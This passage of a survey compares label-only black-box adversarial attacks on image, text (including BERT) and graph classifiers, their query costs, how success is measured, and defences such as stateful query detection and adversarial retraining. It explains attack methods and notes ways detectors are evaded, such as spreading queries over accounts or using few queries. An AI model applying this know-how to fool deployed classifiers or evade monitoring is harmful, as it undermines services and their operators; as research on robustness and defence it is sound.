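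| Yahoo | 5.6% | 8.4% | 10.9% |
| Yelp | 5.8% | 9.0% | 18.3% |
| IMDB | 2.9% | 4.5% | 13.6% |

On the short reviews in MR, the two parts matter about equally. On IMDB, removing the gradient estimate adds 1.6 percentage points and removing restoration adds 10.7. But removing restoration also weakens the gradient estimate, because the attack then makes it further from the boundary, where labels carry less information. The experiment therefore probably understates what a gradient estimate can do, though it still shows that the estimate can't do much without restoration.

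The difference between images and the other domains in the last step, returning to a valid input, is partly one of degree. Pixel values in an ordinary file are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an image attack that works with fractions has already relaxed its input. This usually works because 256 levels are fine enough. But when Shi and colleagues rounded every image before querying the model, Sign-OPT made little progress on vit_s16. A graph edge has only two levels, so rounding does far more damage. LeapAttack and the graph attack both deal with this by querying only real texts and real graphs, so every label they receive is for an input the attacker can submit.

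### Ways to narrow the search

Coarse patterns, patches, synonym sets and node clusters all leave the attacker with fewer options to try. They don't all do the same job.

The choice of coarse patterns is a guess about which changes affect the classifier most. These patterns also help to hide the attack. According to *DeltaBound Attack* (2022), the wave patterns in SurFree make its changes less perceptible. The method in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) restricts the search further, using Bayesian optimisation in a structured, low-dimensional space and then mapping the result back to a full-size image. It was meant for budgets below 1,000 queries.

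Text attacks limit word substitutions to a synonym set mainly to preserve the text's meaning. Without this limit, a substitution may change the text's correct label, whereas an image attack that stops using coarse patterns becomes slower.

A flip inside a node cluster can make a molecule just as impossible as a flip anywhere else. Mu and colleagues use the clusters only to find a starting point, and their gradient stage then searches every pair of nodes, whereas GeoDA keeps to its coarse patterns throughout. Confining the gradient stage to the cluster where the attack began would be an obvious thing to try. This would cut the search from 435 pairs to 45, so the same 100 labels would give much more information about each pair.

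The two methods also search in opposite orders. PAR starts with large squares and moves to smaller ones, to remove as much noise as possible per query. Mu and colleagues' "coarse-grained" search starts with single clusters, then moves to the links between them and finally to the whole graph, to find a starting point with few flips.

### One rule in three spaces

Suppose an attacker can make three changes, in amounts a, b and c, and the label flips when

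3a + 2b + c ≥ 4

The gradient is (3, 2, 1), so a has the most effect per unit. The attacker doesn't know the rule and sees only labels.

If the amounts can take any value, as with pixels, the shortest successful change points along the gradient. It is about (0.86, 0.57, 0.29), with a length of 1.07. If each amount must be 0 or 1, as with edges, no single flip is enough, and two flips are enough only if one of them is a. Flipping a and b gives 5, and flipping a and c gives 4, but flipping b and c gives only 3.

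Now suppose that the changes are words, and that the only synonym available at each position gives a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 2. Changing a and b gives 3.5, as does changing a and c. Changing b and c gives 4, so this is the only pair that flips the label. An attacker who follows the gradient changes a first, then b, and has to change c as well before the label flips. The gradient is accurate, but it gives the effect of one unit of each change, and the attacker can only make each change at the size its synonym allows.

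Restoration gives the right answer in both discrete cases. With all three words changed, the total is 5.5. Restoring a leaves 4 and the label stays wrong, while restoring b or c leaves 3.5 and brings back the correct label. With all three edges flipped, the label stays wrong after undoing b or c but becomes correct after undoing a. Starting from the original input, any one change alone leaves the label as it was, so the attacker can't tell which change matters, which is a good reason to start from a misclassified input.

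With pixels, restoration does worse than a binary search if the attacker measures Euclidean distance. A binary search from (2, 2, 2) towards the original stops at about (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), which has a length of 1.15, only 8% above the minimum. Setting values back to zero one at a time, in any order, leaves a single value of 2, which would be the better result if the attacker counted changed pixels instead. PAR does well despite using Euclidean distance because the noise in many of its squares hardly affects the label, whereas all three amounts here affect it.

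Rounding the pixel solution also happens to work for edges, since (0.86, 0.57, 0.29) becomes (1, 1, 0). But if the label changed at 2.2 instead of 4, the shortest change would be about (0.47, 0.31, 0.16), which rounds to no flips, although flipping edge a alone would be enough. The graph attack avoids this problem by scaling its vector up until it produces a real graph with a different label.

### What happens to the guarantees

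An algorithm can work in a new domain even if its convergence proof doesn't apply there. Cheng and colleagues proved two convergence rates for OPT. If the gradient of the boundary distance changes gradually, the attack needs on the order of d/δ² iterations to bring that gradient below δ, where d is the number of dimensions. If the distance has kinks but its slope is bounded, the attack needs on the order of d²/δ³. A 30-node graph has 435 node pairs, so with d = 435 and δ = 0.1, the second figure is 4,350 times the first.

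With relaxed edges, the gradient has jumps even in the example above, where the rule is linear and no flip cancels another. Suppose a has the largest entry in the attacker's vector. As the attacker scales the vector up, the label flips when the larger of b's and c's entries reaches 0.5. The entry for b determines when this happens until c's overtakes it, so the gradient jumps at the crossover. The objective used by Mu and colleagues has a kink at the same place, but the theorem they prove for it assumes a gradient that changes gradually.

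They did check another assumption of the theorem, that the gradient stays bounded, and measured gradient lengths of about 0.1 on five graphs. This check could hardly have failed. If each of the 100 trials contributes a vector of length 1, with a sign taken from the label, the average can't be longer than 1. Even with completely random signs, its length would typically be about 0.1.

An attack can work on models that its proof doesn't cover, even when the inputs are continuous. OPT's faster convergence rate doesn't apply to the tree models that Cheng and colleagues attacked, because a decision tree's boundary has corners, but OPT still worked on them. LeapAttack is even further from a proven setting, because HopSkipJump's guarantee applies to a smooth margin, which a synonym set doesn't have.

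Some guarantees are specific to discrete inputs. If the filter is linear, Lowd and Meek's spam attack always ends with at most twice the minimum number of changed words. Nobody seems to have proved a comparable guarantee for restoring original words in attacks on neural networks. HQA-Attack stops when no single original word can be restored without the attack failing, but a quite different and smaller set of changed words might also have worked.

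### Borrowing and coincidence

LeapAttack documents most clearly what it took from earlier attacks. Ye and colleagues name Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump and explain which steps of those attacks fail on text. They cite HopSkipJump for the gradient estimate formula, image attacks and HLBB for the random start, and only HLBB for restoring original words.

Mu and colleagues write that their boundary distance is similar to that of existing attacks on image classifiers. They present the one-query comparison as their own proposal and cite no source for it at that point, although Sign-OPT had used the idea two years earlier. They very likely knew of it, since their acknowledgements thank Pin-Yu Chen, a co-author of both OPT and Sign-OPT, as the paper's shepherd (the reviewer who oversees an accepted paper's final changes). They also note that SurFree draws random directions from the same distribution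 as their attack, but they distinguish the two because SurFree uses the directions to find distances rather than to estimate a gradient.

HLBB borrowed much less. Maheshwary and colleagues cite image attacks only for the label-only setting and give no source for restoration.

PAR and HLBB both rely on restoration, but HLBB stops at the first failure, while PAR continues. PAR is the later paper, but it does not cite HLBB, and none of its 40 references is to an attack on text or graphs. Shi and colleagues say PAR slightly resembles attacks that change as few pixels as possible, but they stress the differences.

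*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) includes a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that is of this kind and predates both PAR and HLBB. It starts with every pixel open to change, then repeatedly finds pixels that hardly matter and rules them out until only a minimal set remains. It uses gradients to find these pixels, while PAR and HLBB use trial and error. PAR doesn't cite this attack either. A missing citation can't prove that two groups worked independently, but they probably did, because the idea is so simple.

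No image attack, including PAR, clearly takes a method from label-only attacks on text or graphs. Brendel and colleagues come closest by citing Lowd and Meek in the Boundary Attack paper, but they don't say that they took anything from that work.

### Experiments on more than one kind of input

Few studies directly test whether attack methods carry over between domains. Wang and colleagues started their survey of transferable attacks from a pool of over 300 papers and sorted the attacks into six categories, none of which is for reusing a search procedure on a new kind of input.

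The 2017 GAN attack by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to carrying over between domains, because it runs the same search on images and sentences. It starts from the vector that represents the original input and widens the range around it by 0.01 at a time until a label changes. The vectors have 64 numbers for handwritten digits, 128 for photographs of churches and towers, and 100 for sentences.

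In both domains, more accurate classifiers took larger changes to fool. For digits, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 99%. For sentence pairs, the average distances were 0.12, 0.14 and 0.26 for classifiers with 62%, 70% and 89% accuracy. Distances for digits can't be compared with those for sentences because each domain has its own vector space.

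Zhao and colleagues' method needed far more queries for images than for text, because it drew 5,000 images at each step but only 100 sentences. At those settings, widening the search range to 1.61 for images takes about 800,000 queries, and widening it to 0.26 for text takes about 2,600. A second version that starts with a coarse search was about four times as fast.

The search was also tried on Google Translate, which returns a sentence instead of a class. A yes-or-no test replaced the label, such as whether the German translation had lost one of the two verbs in the English. The search found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation omitted "eating". This supports the claim by Brendel and colleagues that almost any yes-or-no criterion can work.

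The experiment is weak evidence for a common method because only the sampling loop, which is the easy part, carried over between domains. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate generator for each domain, with a different design for text, and relied entirely on the generator to produce valid inputs. The text generator did this imperfectly. In a small study, people judged 78% of the sentences that fooled the most accurate model to be grammatical, and only 58% to be similar to the original.

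Besides testing OPT on digits, Cheng and colleagues used it to attack a tree model trained on HIGGS, a set of particle-collision measurements. The average distance fell from 0.35 after about 4,200 queries to 0.17 after about 29,600. OPT needed no adaptation because the measurements are continuous numbers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would carry over to words or edges.

COIL would allow a better test because its graphs come from pictures of objects. A researcher could train one classifier on the pictures and another on the graphs, then attack both with the same algorithm and budget. The objects and classes would be identical, so only the form of the input would differ. Nobody seems to have done this.

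### A common method or separate searches?

The argument for a common method is that most of these attacks solve the same problem, so an improvement in one domain should be worth trying in the others. Once the attacker has a function of continuous variables to minimise, they can use any optimiser that works without access to gradients. *BOSH* (2019) divides these optimisers into gradient-based ones, which usually converge fast, and probabilistic ones. Bayesian optimisation, which is probabilistic, has worked on images using only labels and, in GRABNEL, on graphs using scores.

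Borrowing from image attacks has also saved queries. Ye and colleagues mention that Microsoft's text service allowed 5,000 free requests a month at the time. Attacking an average Yelp review used about two months' allowance with HLBB and a little over half a month's with LeapAttack. But HQA-Attack did better than LeapAttack on equal budgets, mainly through more thorough restoration, so a text attack can save queries without borrowing from an image method.

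The main argument against transfer is that the parts that helped most were often built for a specific domain, such as restoration and synonym sets in text or the cluster search in graphs. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* argues more generally that seeing only labels turns a continuous problem into a combinatorial search over discrete text. If so, a method designed for smooth spaces relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for text.

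Some image attacks are also combinatorial by choice, which weakens this argument. RayS searches a finite set of directions in which every pixel value goes either up or down, and Liu and colleagues use the same discrete objective for DPAttack. Both do well on images at low budgets. It may therefore be more useful to group attacks by whether they are smooth or combinatorial than by whether they target images. RayS looks like a natural fit for graphs. Each pair of nodes is either connected or not, so nothing would need to be relaxed to continuous values, and clusters of nodes could replace its blocks of pixels.

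## How success and defences differ between images, text and graphs

Papers on image, text and graph attacks measure success in different ways, so their reported figures can't show whether a method works better in one domain than another. Defences are also hard to compare, because several depend on properties of images that words and graph edges don't have.

### What the figures measure

Most label-only image attacks start from a misclassified picture. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, point out that without a defence these attacks always return an image with the wrong label. Image papers therefore report how close the attack gets to the original image after a given number of queries, or how often it gets within a chosen distance. Text papers report the similarity between the original and altered texts and the share of words changed. Graph papers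 report how many graphs the attack causes the model to misclassify within a limit on edge changes.

The percentage of words changed can mislead even within one domain. HLBB changes 10.7% of the words in MR's short reviews (about two words) and 3.1% in IMDB's long ones (about seven words), so the long reviews look easier to attack by percentage but harder by word count. Similarity scores have a different weakness, since most of the text attacks choose their final text by the same similarity measure that they report.

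The number of classes also matters. When a model has only two classes, there is only one wrong label, so untargeted and targeted attacks are the same task. MR, Yelp, NCI1 and both IMDB datasets have two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. Image attacks need much larger changes to produce a chosen label than to produce any wrong label, so the difference in class count alone could distort a comparison between domains.

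Text and graph papers also usually average the size of the change over successful attacks only. In the experiments in *LBA*, TextFooler fooled BERT on 16.1% of AG News texts with 100 queries and changed 6.3% of their words. With 300 queries, it succeeded on 55.9% and changed 14.4%. The average rose because the attack now succeeded on harder texts as well. Mu and colleagues also average edge flips over successful attacks, and their average rises with the budget.

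### One random start, one success rate

In the LeapAttack experiments, Ye and colleagues gave all seven attacks the same random start. Because the start alone decides whether an attack succeeds, all seven reduced BERT's accuracy to the same level, for example 2.8% on AG News. The comparison therefore measures only the quality of the adversarial texts the attacks produced.

The text attacks' shared success rate depends on how many words the random start may change, so a looser limit raises it without improving the search. Maheshwary and colleagues reported that HLBB left BERT with an accuracy of 7.4% on MR and 8.0% on Yahoo, while the figures in the LeapAttack paper are 1.0% and 0.5%. HLBB's own random start changes at most 30% of the words, but Ye and colleagues evidently allowed more, because their starting texts for WordCNN had 39% of words changed on MR and 44% on AG News.

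It also depends on the query budget if the queries used to find the starting point count towards the budget. In *LBA*, the shared rate against BERT on AG News rises from 78.0% with 100 queries to 87.7% with 300.

Success rates can still differ between text attacks under other conditions. Yu and colleagues found that, with 500 queries on three datasets of sentence pairs, TextHacker had a success rate 10.0 to 13.1 percentage points higher than HLBB's and changed a similar share of words. Zhu and colleagues argue that a random start limits both the success rate and the quality of the result, so LimeAttack starts from the original text.

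### Unequal comparisons

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They found that some papers had compared a new attack with older ones that had less information. When they gave one of these older attacks access to surrogate models, the newer paper's claim that its attack was better no longer held.

The LeapAttack comparison has a similar problem. TextFooler normally uses the model's scores, but Ye and colleagues gave it only labels, added the random start, and adapted its later steps to improve similarity. The results listed under TextFooler are therefore for a different attack. This attack still changed fewer words than the version with scores in the HLBB paper on all five classification datasets, including 8.9% against 17.7% on Yahoo.

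Another finding by Suya and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about ranking domains. They adapted existing methods to a less studied setting in which the attacker sees scores for only the few most likely classes. The resulting attack was the best so far in that setting, but it still did worse than label-only attacks, which have less information, probably because researchers have put much more work into label-only attacks. Weaker results on graphs than on images may likewise only mean that fewer people have worked on graphs.

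*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) removes some of these problems by putting 59 attacks on image classifiers into one code base and running 14,950 evaluations. Images far from the decision boundary took more queries, and a Vision Transformer was more robust to query attacks than ResNet-50 or VGG-19. There seems to be no equivalent benchmark for label-only attacks on text or graphs. Samples can also be small. For example, Mu and colleagues attacked only 77 IMDB graphs with GIN as the target, so each graph accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the success rate.

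### Does a synonym keep the correct label?

Suya and colleagues note that the image evaluations they surveyed implicitly assume that the change doesn't alter the correct label. That is reasonable for a change of a few brightness levels, but with text, somebody has to read the result to check that the label is still correct.

Maheshwary and colleagues asked people to label a quarter of HLBB's adversarial examples from IMDB and SNLI without seeing the true labels. The readers gave the original label to 96% of the IMDB reviews and 92% of the SNLI examples. They scored the grammar at 4.4 out of 5 for IMDB and 4.1 for SNLI.

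In *LBA*, volunteers judged 50 altered reviews per attack and dataset, and gave much lower figures for attacks with small query budgets. The table shows their results for all five attacks alongside the share of words changed in the main experiment against BERT, at the same budgets of 100 queries for MR and 700 for IMDB.

| Attack | MR: words changed | MR: label kept | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: label kept |
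|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 27.2% | 62.8% | 19.9% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 16.9% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 17.0% | 67.5% | 10.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 16.2% | 65.2% | 14.0% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 12.4% | 70.4% | 3.9% | 90.6% |

The budget partly explains HLBB's drop from 96% to 64.4% on IMDB, since HLBB had changed six times as many words as in its own paper. But 64.4% is still suspiciously low. When GPT-4o labelled texts from an even smaller budget, it gave the original label to 92.6% of HLBB's Yelp reviews but only 61.0% of its IMDB reviews, even though HLBB had changed more of the words in the Yelp reviews (34%, compared with 23% for IMDB).

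The MR figures are more consistent. GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the unaltered reviews and between 60.6% and 66.2% of the altered ones, close to the volunteers' results. GPT-4o is not an ideal judge, because synonym attacks can fool it too, but both sets of results suggest that about a third of these short reviews no longer convey their original sentiment after the attack.

Independent studies of synonym attacks are also less favourable than the HLBB check:

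- Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two leading attacks and found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. They then raised the similarity limits until people agreed that the meaning had survived, and the success rate fell by over 70 percentage points.
- For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers compared original words with their replacements. They tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning, whether or not they saw the sentence around it.
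- Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that four widely used substitution methods produce a large share of invalid replacements. Methods that use the dictionary WordNet, for example, ignore which sense of a word the sentence intends.
- *Double Perturbation* (2021) includes a useful control. After a synonym substitution, people's reading of the sentiment stayed the same for 85% of ordinary texts and 71% of texts constructed to be vulnerable.

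These results conflict less with the 96% for IMDB than they seem to, because Maheshwary and colleagues asked whether the label still applied, while most of the other researchers asked about meaning or grammar. A long review can contain seven badly chosen words and still be obviously negative. Such a review counts as a success under the usual definition of an adversarial example, but it may not if the attacker also needs readers not to notice the changes.

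*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" success rate, which counts an altered text only if people judge it similar to the original. If label-only papers reported this rate at a fixed query budget, their results would be much easier to compare.

### Molecules and social graphs

Nobody seems to have made a comparable check for graph attacks. Mu and colleagues limit the number of edge flips and assume the correct label stays the same, even though their attack adds about 13 bonds to an average NCI1 molecule.

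Checking whether the label is still correct would be harder for altered molecules than for altered text. The classes in NCI1 record whether a compound was active against lung cancer cells in a laboratory screen, so nobody can find the correct label of an altered molecule by looking at it. Chemistry software could reject molecules in which an atom has too many bonds. That would probably remove many of the successful attacks, but it wouldn't establish the correct labels of the remaining molecules.

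When an attack changes a social graph, it isn't clear what the correct label would mean. In the IMDB actor graphs, the class is a film genre and an added edge stands for a collaboration that never took place, so there is no genre to look up. For the random graphs that Dai and colleagues used, a program can check the labels by counting connected components. These labels are the most reliable of any in the graph attacks, but the task is also the most artificial.

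### Random labels near the boundary

Most image attacks have to query points near the decision boundary, where the model is unsure, so Aithal and Li's defence adds noise only to uncertain predictions. If the highest class score is below a threshold, the defender adds random noise to all the scores before choosing a label. Noise has to be heavy to change a label, and adding it to every prediction would reduce accuracy on ImageNet by up to 5%.

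With a threshold of 0.3, the defence lowered accuracy on ImageNet by between 0.5% and 1.5%. It reduced the success of targeted label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, from 100% to 0%. That test used 100 ImageNet pictures. The attacks were unmodified, so an attacker who knows about the defence might do better.

Aithal and Li tested the defence only on images, and it would need changes elsewhere. With two classes, the highest score is always at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.3 would never apply. They used a threshold of 0.7 for the ten-class image datasets, but with two classes the noise would have little effect over much of the range from 0.5 to 0.7. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, noise of the strength they used changes the label only about 8% of the time.

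A bigger problem is that the defence relies on the attack taking small steps. An image attack approaches the boundary gradually, but replacing one word or flipping one edge can take the model from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one. HLBB needs only to find out which side of the boundary a text is on, so many of its queries might never reach the uncertain region.

Defences that change only a model's scores don't help against decision-based attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) targets score-based attacks and, as its name indicates, rescales the model's scores at random. As with defensive distillation, the label stays the same, so an attacker who sees only labels would see no difference.

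### Detecting similar queries

Another defence is to detect an attack from its sequence of queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing past queries and raising an alarm when new ones are too similar to them. The original version checks each account separately, so an attacker can evade it by using several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) instead compares short fingerprints of incoming images across all accounts. It relies on the fact that an attacker who wants a small change must submit at least two nearly identical images.

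This doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but it causes false alarms. Successive frames from a security camera are nearly identical too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* adds a second test to deal with this. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the model's scores on those queries are correlated over time, while its scores on innocent frames should be much less correlated. The defender can use the scores even if the service never reveals them.

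In experiments, the method detected up to 100% of attack sequences with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% detection and 42% false alarms for earlier detectors. Even 6% may be too high in practice. If one sequence in 1,000 came from an attacker, a 6% rate would produce about 60 false alarms for every real attack.

Attacks that need fewer queries are also harder to detect. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected 95% to 100% of runs of competing image attacks but did much worse against DPAttack, which often needs few queries.

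This defence has moved further from images than the others discussed here. *MalProtect* (2023) applies it to malware classifiers, and lists poor similarity measures among the weaknesses of earlier detectors. The similarity measure has to change with the type of input. Image detectors compare small windows of pixels. For text, counting shared words might be enough, since most of HLBB's queries differ in only a few words. A graph detector would have to recognise the same graph after someone has renumbered its nodes, which is harder. Mu and colleagues did not test their attack against such a defence, although the attack uses about 1,800 queries on variants of one graph.

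### Retraining on adversarial examples

Maheshwary and colleagues ran HLBB on 10% of the training texts from IMDB and SNLI, added the altered texts to the training data and retrained BERT. Accuracy under a new attack rose by 15%, presumably in percentage points, since accuracy on IMDB started at 1.1%. If so, the attack would still succeed on most texts. They don't state how retraining affected BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts.

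Ye and colleagues report that figure for a different kind of retraining, which uses examples from the gradient-based attack HotFlip. The table shows accuracy on ordinary texts and after a label-only attack. The "ordinary" and "retrained" models may differ in other training details.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary: before attack | After | Retrained: before attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, AG News | 90.4% | 1.4% | 92.4% | 6.1% |
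| WordLSTM, AG News | 90.2% | 5.7% | 94.3% | 7.3% |
| WordCNN, IMDB | 87.8% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 6.3% |
| WordLSTM, IMDB | 89.3% | 0.3% | 89.3% | 10.3% |

Retraining barely reduced accuracy here, but it gave little protection. It also changed the ranking of the attacks. On AG News, HLBB changed fewer words than TextHoaxer when attacking the ordinary WordCNN (10.3% versus 12.5%), but more when attacking the retrained one (10.8% versus 8.0%). A ranking from undefended models may therefore not hold for defended ones.

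Adversarial training is the only one of these defences that researchers have clearly tested against label-only attacks on both images and text. It makes few assumptions about the input, because the defender only needs adversarial examples with correct labels, but correct labels are harder to ensure for graphs.

Mu and colleagues didn't try retraining because, they said, there was no white-box attack on their models. But they adapted a white-box attack to train a detector, and HLBB's retraining didn't need one. Mu and colleagues could have used their own attack for retraining. At the speed they report, running it on a tenth of the NCI1 training graphs would have taken about 17 hours.

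### Two defences for graphs

Mu and colleagues built a detector by training a graph neural network to tell ordinary graphs from adversarial ones. Unlike similar-query detection, it classifies each graph separately. It relies on attacks leaving a recognisable trace in a graph's structure, and on the defender having examples of the right attack to train on.

On COIL, 47.5% of the adversarial graphs evaded the detector. Detection was better on IMDB, where one version missed only 13%, probably because the attack flips about four times as many edges there. On NCI1, the best version missed 25% and wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary graphs, a high false-positive rate for a service with mostly honest users. When trained on examples from a different attack, the detectors missed about 70% on NCI1.

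The test may understate the detector's effectiveness in one respect, because Mu and colleagues tested it only on finished adversarial graphs, which they had made with no detector in place. In use, it would screen every query, including the heavily altered graphs at the start of the search. An attacker who got no labels for half of those early graphs might never produce a finished one.

Mu and colleagues' other defence, adapted from work on classifying single nodes, filters the graph before classifying it. It uses singular value decomposition to write the table of edges as a sum of patterns ordered by strength, then keeps only the strongest. This assumes that an attack mostly affects the weak patterns. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, is a similar defence for images, and using GPT-4o to simplify claims before fact-checking did much the same for text.

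On graphs, the filter removes useful structure along with the attack. When Mu and colleagues kept fewer than about 35% of the patterns, GIN's accuracy on ordinary graphs fell, sharply on NCI1 and COIL. Keeping more preserved accuracy but left the attack effective. Even with 95% of the patterns removed, up to 40% of the adversarial NCI1 graphs still fooled the model. On IMDB, however, removing 95% slightly improved accuracy on ordinary graphs. An average IMDB graph has only 20 nodes, so removing 95% leaves a single pattern, and GIN may need little more than the overall density of links to classify the graphs by genre.
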